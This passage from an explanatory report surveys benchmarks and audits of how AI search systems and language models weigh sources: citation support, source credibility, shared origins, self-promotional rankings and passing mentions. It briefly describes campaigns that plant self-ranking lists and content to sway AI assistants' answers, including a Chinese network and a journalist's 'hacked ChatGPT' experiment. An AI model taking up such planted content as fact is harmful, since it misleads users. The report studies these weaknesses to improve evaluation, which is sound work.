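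Recent tests also cover systems that search the live web, including deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40 and 80 percent, depending on the system. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

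When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models confuse facts when combining more passages. But some of the failures may come from how they paired claims with pages. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph can lose points for sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews, but those are short summaries, so the rates aren't comparable.

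None of this measures the quality of the source, even when a score's name suggests it does. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks, includes a measure called FACT. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to calculate the percentage of correctly supported citations. *DREAM* (2026), which sorts the measures of several benchmarks into categories, places FACT under "source quality", so developers should check what a score under that heading measures.

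### Grading the cited pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades the web pages that systems use as sources, rather than their answers. It takes 20 questions from each of five existing collections, which cover shopping requests, questions that combine several facts, claims to check, debates, and questions from Quora. It tests eight language models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, three versions of Gemini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar Pro), ordinary Google search, and three search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). The 12 systems produced 3,996 sources for the 100 questions.

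A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Three concern the content: relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, accountability of the author, transparency about ownership, authority of the domain and clarity of layout. Two graduate students had graded 45 pages by hand to guide the scoring model. Its average error against their grades was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the metric. Jin and colleagues measured this on the same 45 pages they had used to develop the model, so it may do worse on new ones.

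GPT-5 came first with 89 points out of 100 and led on six of the eight metrics. Grok 4.1 Fast had 83 and Gensee 82. Google search came seventh with 80, and Tavily was last with 78. The bottom nine systems were about three points apart, so their order means little. GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's results. They were slightly less relevant than Google's top five results but scored much higher for ownership and neutrality.

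Jin and colleagues also connected two DeepSeek models to the search tools. The model without step-by-step reasoning scored 70 with Tavily and 76 with Gensee, matching the reasoning model's score with Tavily. This suggests that a better search tool can make up for a weaker model. But one co-author, Yiying Zhang, is affiliated with GenseeAI, so the Gensee results are not independent.

SourceBench's ownership metric measures whether a site discloses who is behind it, not whether the source is independent. A page gets 5 points if the site gives an address and phone number and identifies who runs or funds it. Tarnbeck's own product page could easily get full marks. The retired engineer's blog would probably score lower, and it would get only 3 for domain authority, the usual score for a working blog with no reputation. A scorer that read the Brownsville company's largely fictional site without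 calling its phone numbers might well have rated its ownership highly.

The relevance metric comes closer to measuring depth, because a page must answer the question fully to get the top score. But a passing mention can fully answer a simple question, such as what year Tarnbeck was founded.

Other benchmarks sort sources into types or tiers. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, places web addresses in four tiers of authority and deducts points as a page gets older. The top tier in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) contains regulatory filings and similar disclosures, including company press releases whose figures fall under securities law. Ranking these disclosures highest is reasonable for a company's revenue, since the company produces the figure and can face penalties for misreporting it. However, a source in the top tier may also have the greatest stake in the subject.

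*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a judge that assigns each source to one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. The flag tests one kind of independence, but it would not detect a newspaper article copied from a manufacturer.

### Website ratings and website counts

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann et al., 2026) collects 3,077 information-seeking questions from real conversations with chatbots and tests three models on them. For each model, it measures credibility as the share of retrieved informational websites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly. It reports results separately for factual questions and for analytical ones, which call for comparison, advice or judgment.

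| Model | Highly credible, factual questions | Highly credible, analytical questions | Different domains, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 75.8% | 802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 71.7% | 5,844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 70.1% | 4,950 |

The model with the most credible sources did not benefit most from search. Gemini had the lowest share of credible sources, but turning on search raised its factual accuracy from 0.867 to 0.916. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose only from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude's fell slightly. The credibility ratings cover only Western outlets, so questions in most other languages would need a different measure.

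Ceron and colleagues count different domains because they want users to see a variety of perspectives. This count is a poor measure of whether sources share an origin, since forty reprints of one agency dispatch count as forty domains, and two unrelated trials in the same medical journal count as one. The "Citation Health" measure in *Super Research* (2026) has a similar weakness. It flags reports that rely too heavily on one reference, but a model could avoid the flag by citing several copies of that reference in turn.

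Ratings for whole websites are also of little use for platforms where anyone can publish, because one rating for YouTube has to cover both a manufacturer's advertisement and an engineer's test. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together supplied almost 13 percent of the 61,212 references that Xu and colleagues collected from AI Overviews.

### Explaining why a source is in the story

*LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) presents a benchmark, developed at Santa Clara University, that tests whether a model can find the people, organizations and documents a reporter used in a news article. For each sourced statement, the model records the statement and the source's type, name, title and justification. The justification is the text that explains why the source is in the story, such as what someone witnessed or how the reporter obtained a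 document. Trained students prepared the answer key, which covers 645 statements in 43 articles.

The 13 models scored from about 80 to 93 percent on types, names and titles. The best score for finding the statements was 84 percent. Scores were by far the lowest for justification, where Claude 4 Sonnet did best with 56 percent and Llama 4 Maverick scored only 28 percent.

A source's title usually appears next to the name in a familiar form, while a justification can appear anywhere in the article, in any wording, and the reader may have to infer its connection to the quotation. One New York Times story reported that a statement about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came from an email the newspaper had seen. All three models whose answers Vincent and colleagues show for this example left the justification field blank. The models did better when the justification came right after the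 source's name.

Some of the errors may come from the answer key. In an article about voting rights after prison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that a man named King was included because he was a former felon who had regained the right to vote. Vincent and colleagues marked this wrong because the students had chosen a passage about King's first chance to vote. Both seem like sensible reasons to quote him. The students also agreed with each other least on justifications, though their agreement was still high at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

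This skill is useful for tracing origins because a justification often shows how the source knows something. A model that misses the words "viewed by The New York Times" may mistake an article based on the original email for a secondhand account. But the benchmark covers only one article at a time, so it can't test whether a model detects that two articles used the same email.

### When more than one page is correct

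Some benchmarks have an answer key that names the page where each fact appears. Testers can then score citations quickly, but correct citations are marked wrong if the same fact also appears on a page the key doesn't list. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report on an election in which 92 percent of voters saw more mudslinging than before. The answer key lists only a chart on page 7, so a model that cites the same figure on page 34 gets zero.

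One study examined 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5 percent of the test questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark listed for it. In the other, 28 percent had an unlisted passage or image that was enough to establish a required fact. An AI model made these annotations. Two people then checked a sample and found that the model had missed some copies, so the true rates may be closer to a third.

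The mistakes change which systems rank highest. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems on one of the benchmarks, giving credit for equivalent passages. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11 percent of the pairwise rankings reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, while a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favored systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient passage.

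Hiding the listed passage to see whether the answer changes doesn't solve the problem when the document contains a copy. In such documents, Yuan and colleagues found that 41 to 56 percent of the models' correct answers stayed correct without the listed passage but became wrong once every known copy was hidden too.

Their remedy is to list all the places that establish a fact and accept any of them. On the web, a tester also needs to track which pages share an origin. Tarnbeck's page and a faithful reprint may both support the sentence "Tarnbeck reports a 30 percent saving", so a model should get credit for citing either, but if it cites both, they should count as one origin.

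### The benchmark that scores shared origins

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSEG-Bench, a benchmark that counts the separate origins, or "evidence roots", of the cited pages. It applies a series of checks to a question, the retrieved pages and the cited answer. The first three test whether a main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited pages support it, and whether those pages have at least two separate origins. Later checks cover how the answer combines sources that agree and handles disagreements. The answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all.

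For the third check, counting different websites was useless because nearly every answer passed. When Zhao and colleagues traced cited pages to their origins, 85 of 256 answers (33 percent) failed because several of their cited pages went back to one origin. The answers came from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, and all had already passed a test of correctness. The data come from one service and are mostly in Chinese, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

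CSEG-Bench contains 1,160 cases and tests whether a model can grade answers in this way. Among the models without special training for the task, GLM-5.3-Flash did best, giving the exact grade in 87 percent of cases, while Qwen3-8B did so in 42 percent. Extra reasoning did not always help, and Gemma 4 31B dropped from 30 to 22 percent when it reasoned more.

The grades have a drawback for comparing systems. An answer with one relevant citation gets a 2, and adding a copy of the same page raises it to a 3. For a fact with a single origin, such as a census count, no honest answer can get more than a 3. A good answer that identifies the census bureau as the only source would therefore rank below many answers to easier questions.

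### Which source properties the benchmarks score

| Benchmark | Independence from the subject | Shared origin | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, Gao and colleagues | No | No | No |
| DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Citation tests by Onweller and colleagues | No | No | No |
| SourceBench, Jin and colleagues | No, only open ownership | No | Partly, through relevance |
| *ICBCBench* | No | No | No |
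| *DeepWeb-Bench* | No | No | No |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Partly, through source type and state control | No | No |
| WildSEEK, Ceron and colleagues | No | No, only different domains | No |
| *Super Research* | No | No, only reliance on one reference | No |
| Santa Clara benchmark, Vincent and colleagues | No | Partly, within one article | No |
| Rescored document tests, Yuan and colleagues | No | No, only repeated facts | No |
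| CSEG-Bench, Zhao and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

No benchmark in the table fully scores depth or independence from the subject, and only CSEG-Bench scores shared origin across pages. Outside the table, the SMeL Test deals with low-credibility pages, and FORCEBENCH and Sufficient Context are relevant to passing mentions.

Part of the difficulty is that most of these benchmarks score a citation, a page or a website, while independence and depth also depend on the subject and the claim. A benchmark that measured them would need to name the subject and the claim in every test case, and its developers would have to find out who supplied the information on each page.

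## Testing how models treat self-published and low-credibility pages

A company's own page affects an answer only if the search finds it and the model relies on it. Audits of working products count the pages cited under answers, and those counts reflect both steps. In a controlled test, the tester gives the model the pages directly and can see how much each one changes the answer.

### How often AI search cites company pages

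Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, combined three sets of answers about 128 brands in 13 languages. Żatuchin used only the largest set, which covers 66 brands, to measure how often the answers cited brands' own sites. Of its 131,512 citations, 17.6 percent led to a website associated with the brand. An earlier version of the audit gave 14.3 percent, but Żatuchin withdrew that figure because the list of brand names behind it is missing from the public data.

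The "associated" category is approximate because a program inferred each brand's main website from labels already in the data. It may include dealerships and miss subsidiaries with different names, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

Brand-associated sites made up 20.7 percent of Perplexity's citations, 16.2 percent of OpenAI's and 6.4 percent of Gemini's. More than two thirds of citations came from Perplexity, so giving the three products equal weight would lower the overall share to about 14 percent. The Gemini figure would have been much less accurate if Żatuchin had not corrected for the many Gemini links that pass through a Google redirect address. Before the correction, the labels showed only one company page in 23,032 citations.

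The other 82.4 percent include Wikipedia but can also include competitors, resellers and sites that reprint the brand's press releases, so they can't all be assumed to be independent sources. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, sorted 149,912 citations and found that 2.9 percent led to the brand's own site and 75.2 percent to other companies' pages. Kumar works for Ranqo, which also sells brand tracking. Most of Kumar's questions don't name a brand ("best running shoes"), while Żatuchin's are about particular brands, which probably explains much of the gap between 2.9 and 17.6 percent.

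*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports an "overwhelming bias" toward earned media, which is coverage in publications and review sites that the brand doesn't own. It also found that Gemini was more likely than other engines to cite brands' own sites, whereas Żatuchin found Gemini the least likely of three. The audits used different questions and classifiers, so their results don't show which finding is right. To measure independence, an audit should at least separate the subject's own pages, pages from other companies with a stake, and pages from publishers with no stake.

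In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested queries that weren't limited to brands. They sent 55,936 queries, many on topics trending in summer 2025, to six AI search engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) and to ordinary Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional engines returned an average of 10.3 on the first page of results. Thirty-seven percent of all the domains appeared only in AI answers. The AI engines' sources were no more credible than the traditional engines', but the credibility ratings cover only news sites, so this comparison excludes pages such as a pump manufacturer's.

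ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than the traditional search engines Google and Bing did, which favored outlets such as CNN. When an agency was the first to report a story, a link to that agency takes the reader closer to the original report. Grok cited no websites in 82 percent of its answers, so a citation audit can't show what those answers drew on.

### Lists in which companies rank themselves first

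Germain told Scientific American that when people ask for the best of something, ChatGPT cites a company's own blog post ranking itself first "in something like 44 percent of cases." His BBC article about his experiment, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), links to the study behind the number, *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025). Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, and the study counts something different from what Germain described.

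Allsopp gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for the best software, products or marketing agencies, and sorted the source links by type of page. "Best X" blog lists made up 43.8 percent of the links. That figure includes lists by any publisher, from independent reviewers to companies that ranked themselves first.

Allsopp separately counted how often a recommended company's own list was among the sources, and found it for 34 percent of the software prompts, 17.2 percent of the agency prompts and 4 percent of the product prompts. If each group had 250 prompts, as the percentages suggest, that is about 18 percent overall. Even this includes some companies that didn't rank themselves first, such as DoorLoop, which came seventh in its own list of rental management software. Germain is right that ChatGPT often cites such lists, but his figure is more than twice what the study supports. The same study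 found that 67.6 percent of 250 ordinary Google results pages for software searches contained a list whose publisher ranked itself first, but that figure doesn't measure what ChatGPT cites.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), published by the vendor Peec AI, tracked the software lists that AI search platforms retrieved most often each week from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11 percent of the citations went to lists in which the publisher promoted its own product. The share was 3.6 percent for ChatGPT and just over 10 percent for both Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. Wells describes this as roughly one in ten citations in AI search, but the sample contains only lists, so the share of all citations must be lower.

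The self-promotional share did not fall over the 12 weeks. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported that citations of lists of every kind fell by 30 percent from December to January. The two findings are compatible because Wells sampled the same number of lists each week and so could not have detected an overall drop.

Wells identified self-promotion by matching the website's name to the products on the list. A company can avoid detection by having someone else publish the list. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a network in China that publishes lists with its clients at the top, aimed at Chinese AI assistants. On the network's core accounts on Bilibili, a video site, lists grew from 16 percent of placements in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, while press releases declined, as the assistants added web search. An audit based only on domain names would classify all these lists as third-party sources.

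### Giving a model a source it should ignore

An audit can't show whether a product cited a poor page because the model trusted it or because the search found nothing better. In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) controlled what the models received. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of particular sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial tracts. Each document is labeled with its supposed source. Because the subjects don't exist, a model can't answer from memory.

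The test has three tasks, and in all of them the prompt tells the model to discard untrustworthy sources. In the task on ignoring dubious sources, the answer appears only in an unreliable document mixed in with 15 irrelevant ones, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the task on contradictions, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should choose the reliable document's number. In the filtering task, the model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and another model checks whether the summary includes the unreliable document's fact. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable source is fan fiction and the reliable one, if present, is Britannica.

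| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Summary from both | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica's number over the story's, so it could tell the two sources apart. Yet when the story was the only source, o3 repeated the story's number almost every time. The hot dog ranking also succeeded when it was the only source. Testers who always pair a bad page with a good one would miss this problem.

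Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on summaries but still made mistakes. In one case it reasoned that fan fiction is not a factual source and that corroboration was needed. It then drafted a vague sentence about grants for local projects, but its final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

Models made more errors on real news than on invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and planted a conflicting detail in each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3 percent on the invented documents to 28.8 percent, perhaps because both articles sounded like news. Gemini's rose from 9.3 to 24 percent, mostly because it declined to answer. For example, when it was asked about the color of Colin Powell's shirt, its response rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy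 but still gave the answer "I don't know".

The scoring is harsh when fan fiction is the only source, because any answer other than an abstention counts as an error. A model that replied "a fan fiction story gives the budget as $9.5 billion" would be marked wrong, although that answer is true and tells the reader where the number came from. The documents also differ in both style and label, so the results don't show which one a model responded to. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, but the test generates new documents on demand, so a builder can rerun it on a current model without worrying that the model saw the answers in training.

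### How repetition reverses a source ranking

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed differences of style by presenting the facts as plain tables. Two tables about an invented person might agree on everything except nationality. The researchers first ask for the person's nationality without naming any sources, and record the probability that the model assigns to each answer. They then attribute one table to a government registry, say, and the other to a social media user, and ask again. The source preference is the change in probability:

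source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 52 percent without sources, and 77 percent when table A comes from the registry and table B from the social media user. Its preference for the registry is the difference, 25 percentage points, which excludes any leaning toward A unrelated to the source. Schuster and colleagues also show each pair of tables in both orders, because models tend to favor a particular position, and average the results over 7,440 pairs.

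They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Overall, the models ranked government first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any named source to one marked as having none, and all tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

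Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources over social media users, and repeated text influenced them far more than the number of users behind it. When two tables from different social media users contradicted one from a government source, all the models switched to the social media answer, and the preference moved by an average of 33.9 points. That could be defensible if the two users had found the fact independently. But showing one user's table twice moved the preference by 30.0 points, even though the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers instead named both users above a single table, the preference moved by only 6.2 points and the models kept the government answer.

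Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess the sources and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility worked better.

Builders shouldn't assume the models' ranking is correct. Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend any fixed order and note that lobbyists can capture institutions. The ranking also compares kinds of source, without considering whether a source is independent of its subject.

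The experiment is also far from a normal conversation. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and reasoning models did better on most of the SMeL Test. In one version, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", but most models seldom used it, even when the tables had no sources and nothing else to distinguish them. The ranking stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

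### Misjudging a source and failing to use the judgment

Asking a model which source it trusts is much easier than measuring its behavior, but the answers can mislead. Schuster and colleagues asked each of their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 contrasts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it showed in its behavior, but more strongly. In 38 cases, almost one in five, the model significantly preferred one source when asked directly and the other when answering a question.

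A model can give a bad source too much weight because it misjudges the source as good, or because it correctly judges the source as bad but doesn't act on that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measure both faults with a test called Learn2Discern, described in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. They then tell it that a particular news site gives a certain number, and ask the question again. The site's number is either correct or distorted to between a third and three times the true value. The 132 news sites vary in popularity and reliability, with reliability scores taken from a composite of existing expert ratings.

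A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more in response to a reliable site than an unreliable one. In nearly 670,000 trials, 13 models showed almost no such tendency, with correlations between a site's reliability and the size of the change ranging from 0.019 to 0.06. GPT-5 was the best at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it, doing so 92 percent of the time, but its correlation was only 0.032. Larger and newer models were generally better at recognizing true numbers but not at weighing sources.

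To find out whether the models misjudged sources or failed to use their own judgments, Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering again. The models were only moderately good at judging sources, since their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' ratings. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.089 with the experts' ratings and 0.46 with the models' own. The last figure would be near 1 if misjudging sources were the only fault, so failing to use their own judgments was also a substantial fault.

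The distinction matters to builders because the two errors need different remedies. A model that mistakes a manufacturer's site for an independent laboratory needs better information about who owns the site. That information won't help much if the model correctly identifies the manufacturer but still states its sales claims as fact. Asking a model to rate the source first improved its weighing of sources, though 0.089 is still very low.

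The models' answers correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations were weak. Popularity also matters in deployed search. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per 100, and that turning on web search barely changed this.

In Learn2Discern, the model has only the user's word that the site published the number, so it might sensibly ignore the site's reputation if it doubts the user. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore retested two models, either telling them that a web search had confirmed the attribution or presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar. Neither version included a full article with its author, evidence and links, so models may do better with a real page.

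Models can use evidence about reliability well when the prompt contains it. In one experiment in Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the prompt listed 20 weeks of river-level forecasts by two invented villagers, along with the outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models rated new forecasts from the better forecaster as more believable, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the low scores on Learn2Discern may therefore come from the difficulty of recalling a news site's reputation from its name alone and applying it.

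### Whether models' ratings follow the experts' reasons

A model can also agree with the experts' ratings for the wrong reasons. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the text of 2,302 news sites' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified between 85 and 97 percent of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini classified a third of them as unreliable.

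Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords explaining each verdict. For reliable outlets, these included "local news", "factual reporting" and "neutral tone". For unreliable ones, they included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and the models picked out words from the pages such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Some of NewsGuard's criteria, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors, often can't be checked from the home page alone.

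Judging by tone works fairly well for news outlets because many unreliable ones are sensational. It should work badly for company pages, which are usually calm and specific, so the fictional storage company in Brownsville would probably have passed. Judging by tone can also introduce political bias, and all three models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. However, the keywords are only the models' own explanations and may not be what produced the verdicts. A tester could check by rewriting a page in a different tone and seeing whether the rating changes.

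### Changing only the publisher's relation to the subject

None of these controlled tests isolates the effect of the publisher's stake in the subject. A builder can test this by keeping the text the same and changing only the publisher's owner.

In another experiment, Guan attributed the same obscure New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In 10 of 12 comparisons, models judged the statement more credible when it was attributed to the spiritual leader, although people in an earlier study had favored the scientist. When Guan reworded the statements in the vocabulary of physics, 10 of the 12 comparisons favored the physicist. The effect of a source can therefore reverse with the wording. Testers need to keep the text fixed when they change the source, or they can't tell which caused the difference, and they need to repeat the test with more than one text.

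The tester could write a review of the imaginary P40 pump from "Holm Pump Laboratory" that names Tarnbeck as the maker, gives the width of the inlet pipe and reports that the pump uses 30 percent less electricity than comparable pumps. One version of the page has the line "Owner: Tarnbeck" and the other has "Owner: Redmere", an invented furniture company. Everything else is identical, including the laboratory's name. Replacing the laboratory with a university would be a worse test, because the model might respond to the university's prestige. The tester should swap the names Tarnbeck and Redmere throughout in half of the trials, in case the model favors one of them.

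The tester then asks, in separate conversations, whether the P40 saves electricity and how wide its inlet pipe is. The measure is how often the model states the page's claim as fact, without attributing it to the laboratory or mentioning the owner. Here is what a good result might look like, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Stated as fact, owner is Redmere | Stated as fact, owner is Tarnbeck | Shift |
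|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 30 percent less electricity | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Width of the inlet pipe | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The shift should be large for the electricity claim, where the manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate, and small for the pipe claim. A model that ignores ownership would show almost no shift on either claim, while one that has learned to distrust anything from a manufacturer would show a large shift on both. A tester who measured only the electricity claim might mistake this over-discounting for good judgment.

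A useful follow-up is to ask the model, in a new conversation, whether the publisher has a stake in the pump. An answer of no means the model missed the connection, while a yes with no shift on the electricity claim means it detected the connection but failed to use it.

With 400 trials for each version, the margin of error on a shift is at most about 7 points, but only if the trials use different products and texts. Running one prompt 400 times would mostly repeat one result, as Guan found when models gave nearly the same rating each time. The tester should also try the ownership line in different places. If the shift appears when the line is at the top of the page but not when it is in the footer, the builder can try moving the information before retraining the model.

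## Testing whether models distinguish passing mentions from substantive coverage

A model that handles source ownership well can still mistake one sentence in an independent newspaper for substantive coverage of the subject. No published test appears to measure directly whether models make this mistake when they write cited answers, though the closest experiments each cover part of the problem. Onweller and colleagues recommend that search systems prioritize depth of understanding over the number of sources, but none of their three metrics measures depth.

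### Four ways to measure depth

The simplest measure is the share of a text that concerns the subject. A program can count the sentences that name the subject or refer back to it, then divide by the total. A publicist can push this share close to 100 percent by writing a long press release. The measure also penalizes long works. A 20-page chapter on a town makes up only 3 percent of a 600-page regional history, but it may be the best existing account of the town.

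Counting distinct facts about the subject is fairer to a chapter in a long book, because its facts count the same as they would in a pamphlet. If the aim is to measure what a page adds, the count should exclude facts that the other retrieved pages already contain. A press release can also score high, because a product announcement may list dozens of specifications.

Centrality is whether a text is about the subject. A two-line notice that a company has appointed a finance director is entirely about the appointment, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

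Labelers can also look for analysis, meaning explanation, comparison or checking that the subject did not supply. This is the hardest of the four to automate because a publicist can imitate it with a paragraph on market trends and a quotation from a paid consultant. Software could help by listing the people a reporter quoted, but the models in Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) still made many errors in finding sourced statements.

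A long press release can score highly on share, facts and centrality, so the label sheet for the P40 pump records independence separately.

### Which names a text is about

Researchers have studied centrality under the name "entity salience." An entity is a person, organization, place or other thing that a text mentions, and it is salient if the text is about it. *Leveraging Contextual Information for Effective Entity Salience Detection* (Bhowmik, Ponza and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for detecting salient entities on four collections of news articles. In the largest, NYT-Salience, an entity counts as salient if it appears in the abstract of a New York Times article, and 14 percent of entities do. WN-Salience bases salience on the categories that Wikinews writers gave their articles. People judged salience for the other two, SEL and EntSUM.

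The table gives F1 scores for picking out the salient entities, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Method | NYT-Salience | WN-Salience | SEL | EntSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline names the entity | 48.5 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 28.4 |
| The text mentions the entity often | 53.6 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 51.0 |
| Flan-UL2, prompted without training for the task | 43.5 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| Best small model trained for the task | 82.1 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 63.0 |

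The prompted models called too many entities salient. On SEL, Flan-UL2 found 98 percent of the salient entities, but only 17 percent of the entities it picked were salient. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 labeled every entity in all four collections salient. These scores are out of date because current models are far more capable, but a tester should still check for this error, because it amounts to mistaking passing mentions for substantive coverage.

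Rules based on counting mentions can miss salient entities. A model that relied on an entity's position and number of mentions identified none of the salient entities that a New York Times article mentioned only once.

In *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) replaced the yes-or-no label with a scale from 0 to 5. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 213 documents and scored each entity by the number of summaries that mention it. In a biography of Albert Einstein, all five would name Einstein, some might name the physicist Niels Bohr, and probably none would name his uncle Jakob. According to *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), about 84.5 percent of entities in a later version of the data score zero.

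GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and giving it three worked examples raised this only to 0.25. It often gave a 3 or 4 to entities whose true score was 1. Lin and Zeldes's own method reached 0.54, but it had an advantage because it generates five summaries and counts the mentions, much as they did to define the scores. GPT-4o was more precise about the most important entities, with about 55 percent of its top scores correct, compared with 24 percent for their method.

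Defining salience through summaries avoids a circularity that *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) criticizes in earlier studies, which defined salience by features of the text that correlate with the ones under study. For example, if a builder labels a page as deep because it repeats a name, finding that repetition predicts depth adds no information. But a summary sentence of at most 380 characters can't mention everything that a long report covers well, so the regional history's chapter on the town would probably score zero.

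### Documents worth citing on Wikipedia

The closest thing to a direct test is Knowledge Base Acceleration, a task that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran at its Text Retrieval Conference in 2012. According to NIST's *Overview*, systems received a stream of documents and a list of entities, and had to pick out the documents central enough to cite in each entity's Wikipedia article.

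The TREC KBA annotations show that a name match alone is a poor guide to how assessors will rate a document. Of the 33,630 annotations in which the document mentioned the entity, assessors rated 7,806 (23 percent) "vital", the top rating, 42 percent "useful", and 35 percent lower.

However, a document can be vital without covering the entity in depth. Reinanda, Meij and de Rijke (2016), in *Document Filtering for Long-tail Entities*, explain that a document can be vital because it reports a new fact soon after it emerges. One sentence announcing a death might qualify. The organizers also advised in TREC KBA (2014) that "neutral" documents, which mention the entity, are often best ignored because they aren't substantive examples either way. Someone testing for passing mentions would want to look at those documents first.

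Reinanda and colleagues built measures of depth that still look useful for people and places that few pages describe. They compared each document's vocabulary with typical sections of Wikipedia articles, counted relationships such as employment, and measured how prominent the entity was relative to others in the text. Combined with measures of timeliness, these features improved on several earlier methods for little-known entities. But the relationship counts cover the whole document, so a program listing sixty speakers and their employers would give every speaker a high count. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) goes further by measuring novelty against competing news articles, which would help with long pages that repeat what others have reported.

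### What deletion debates can teach a model

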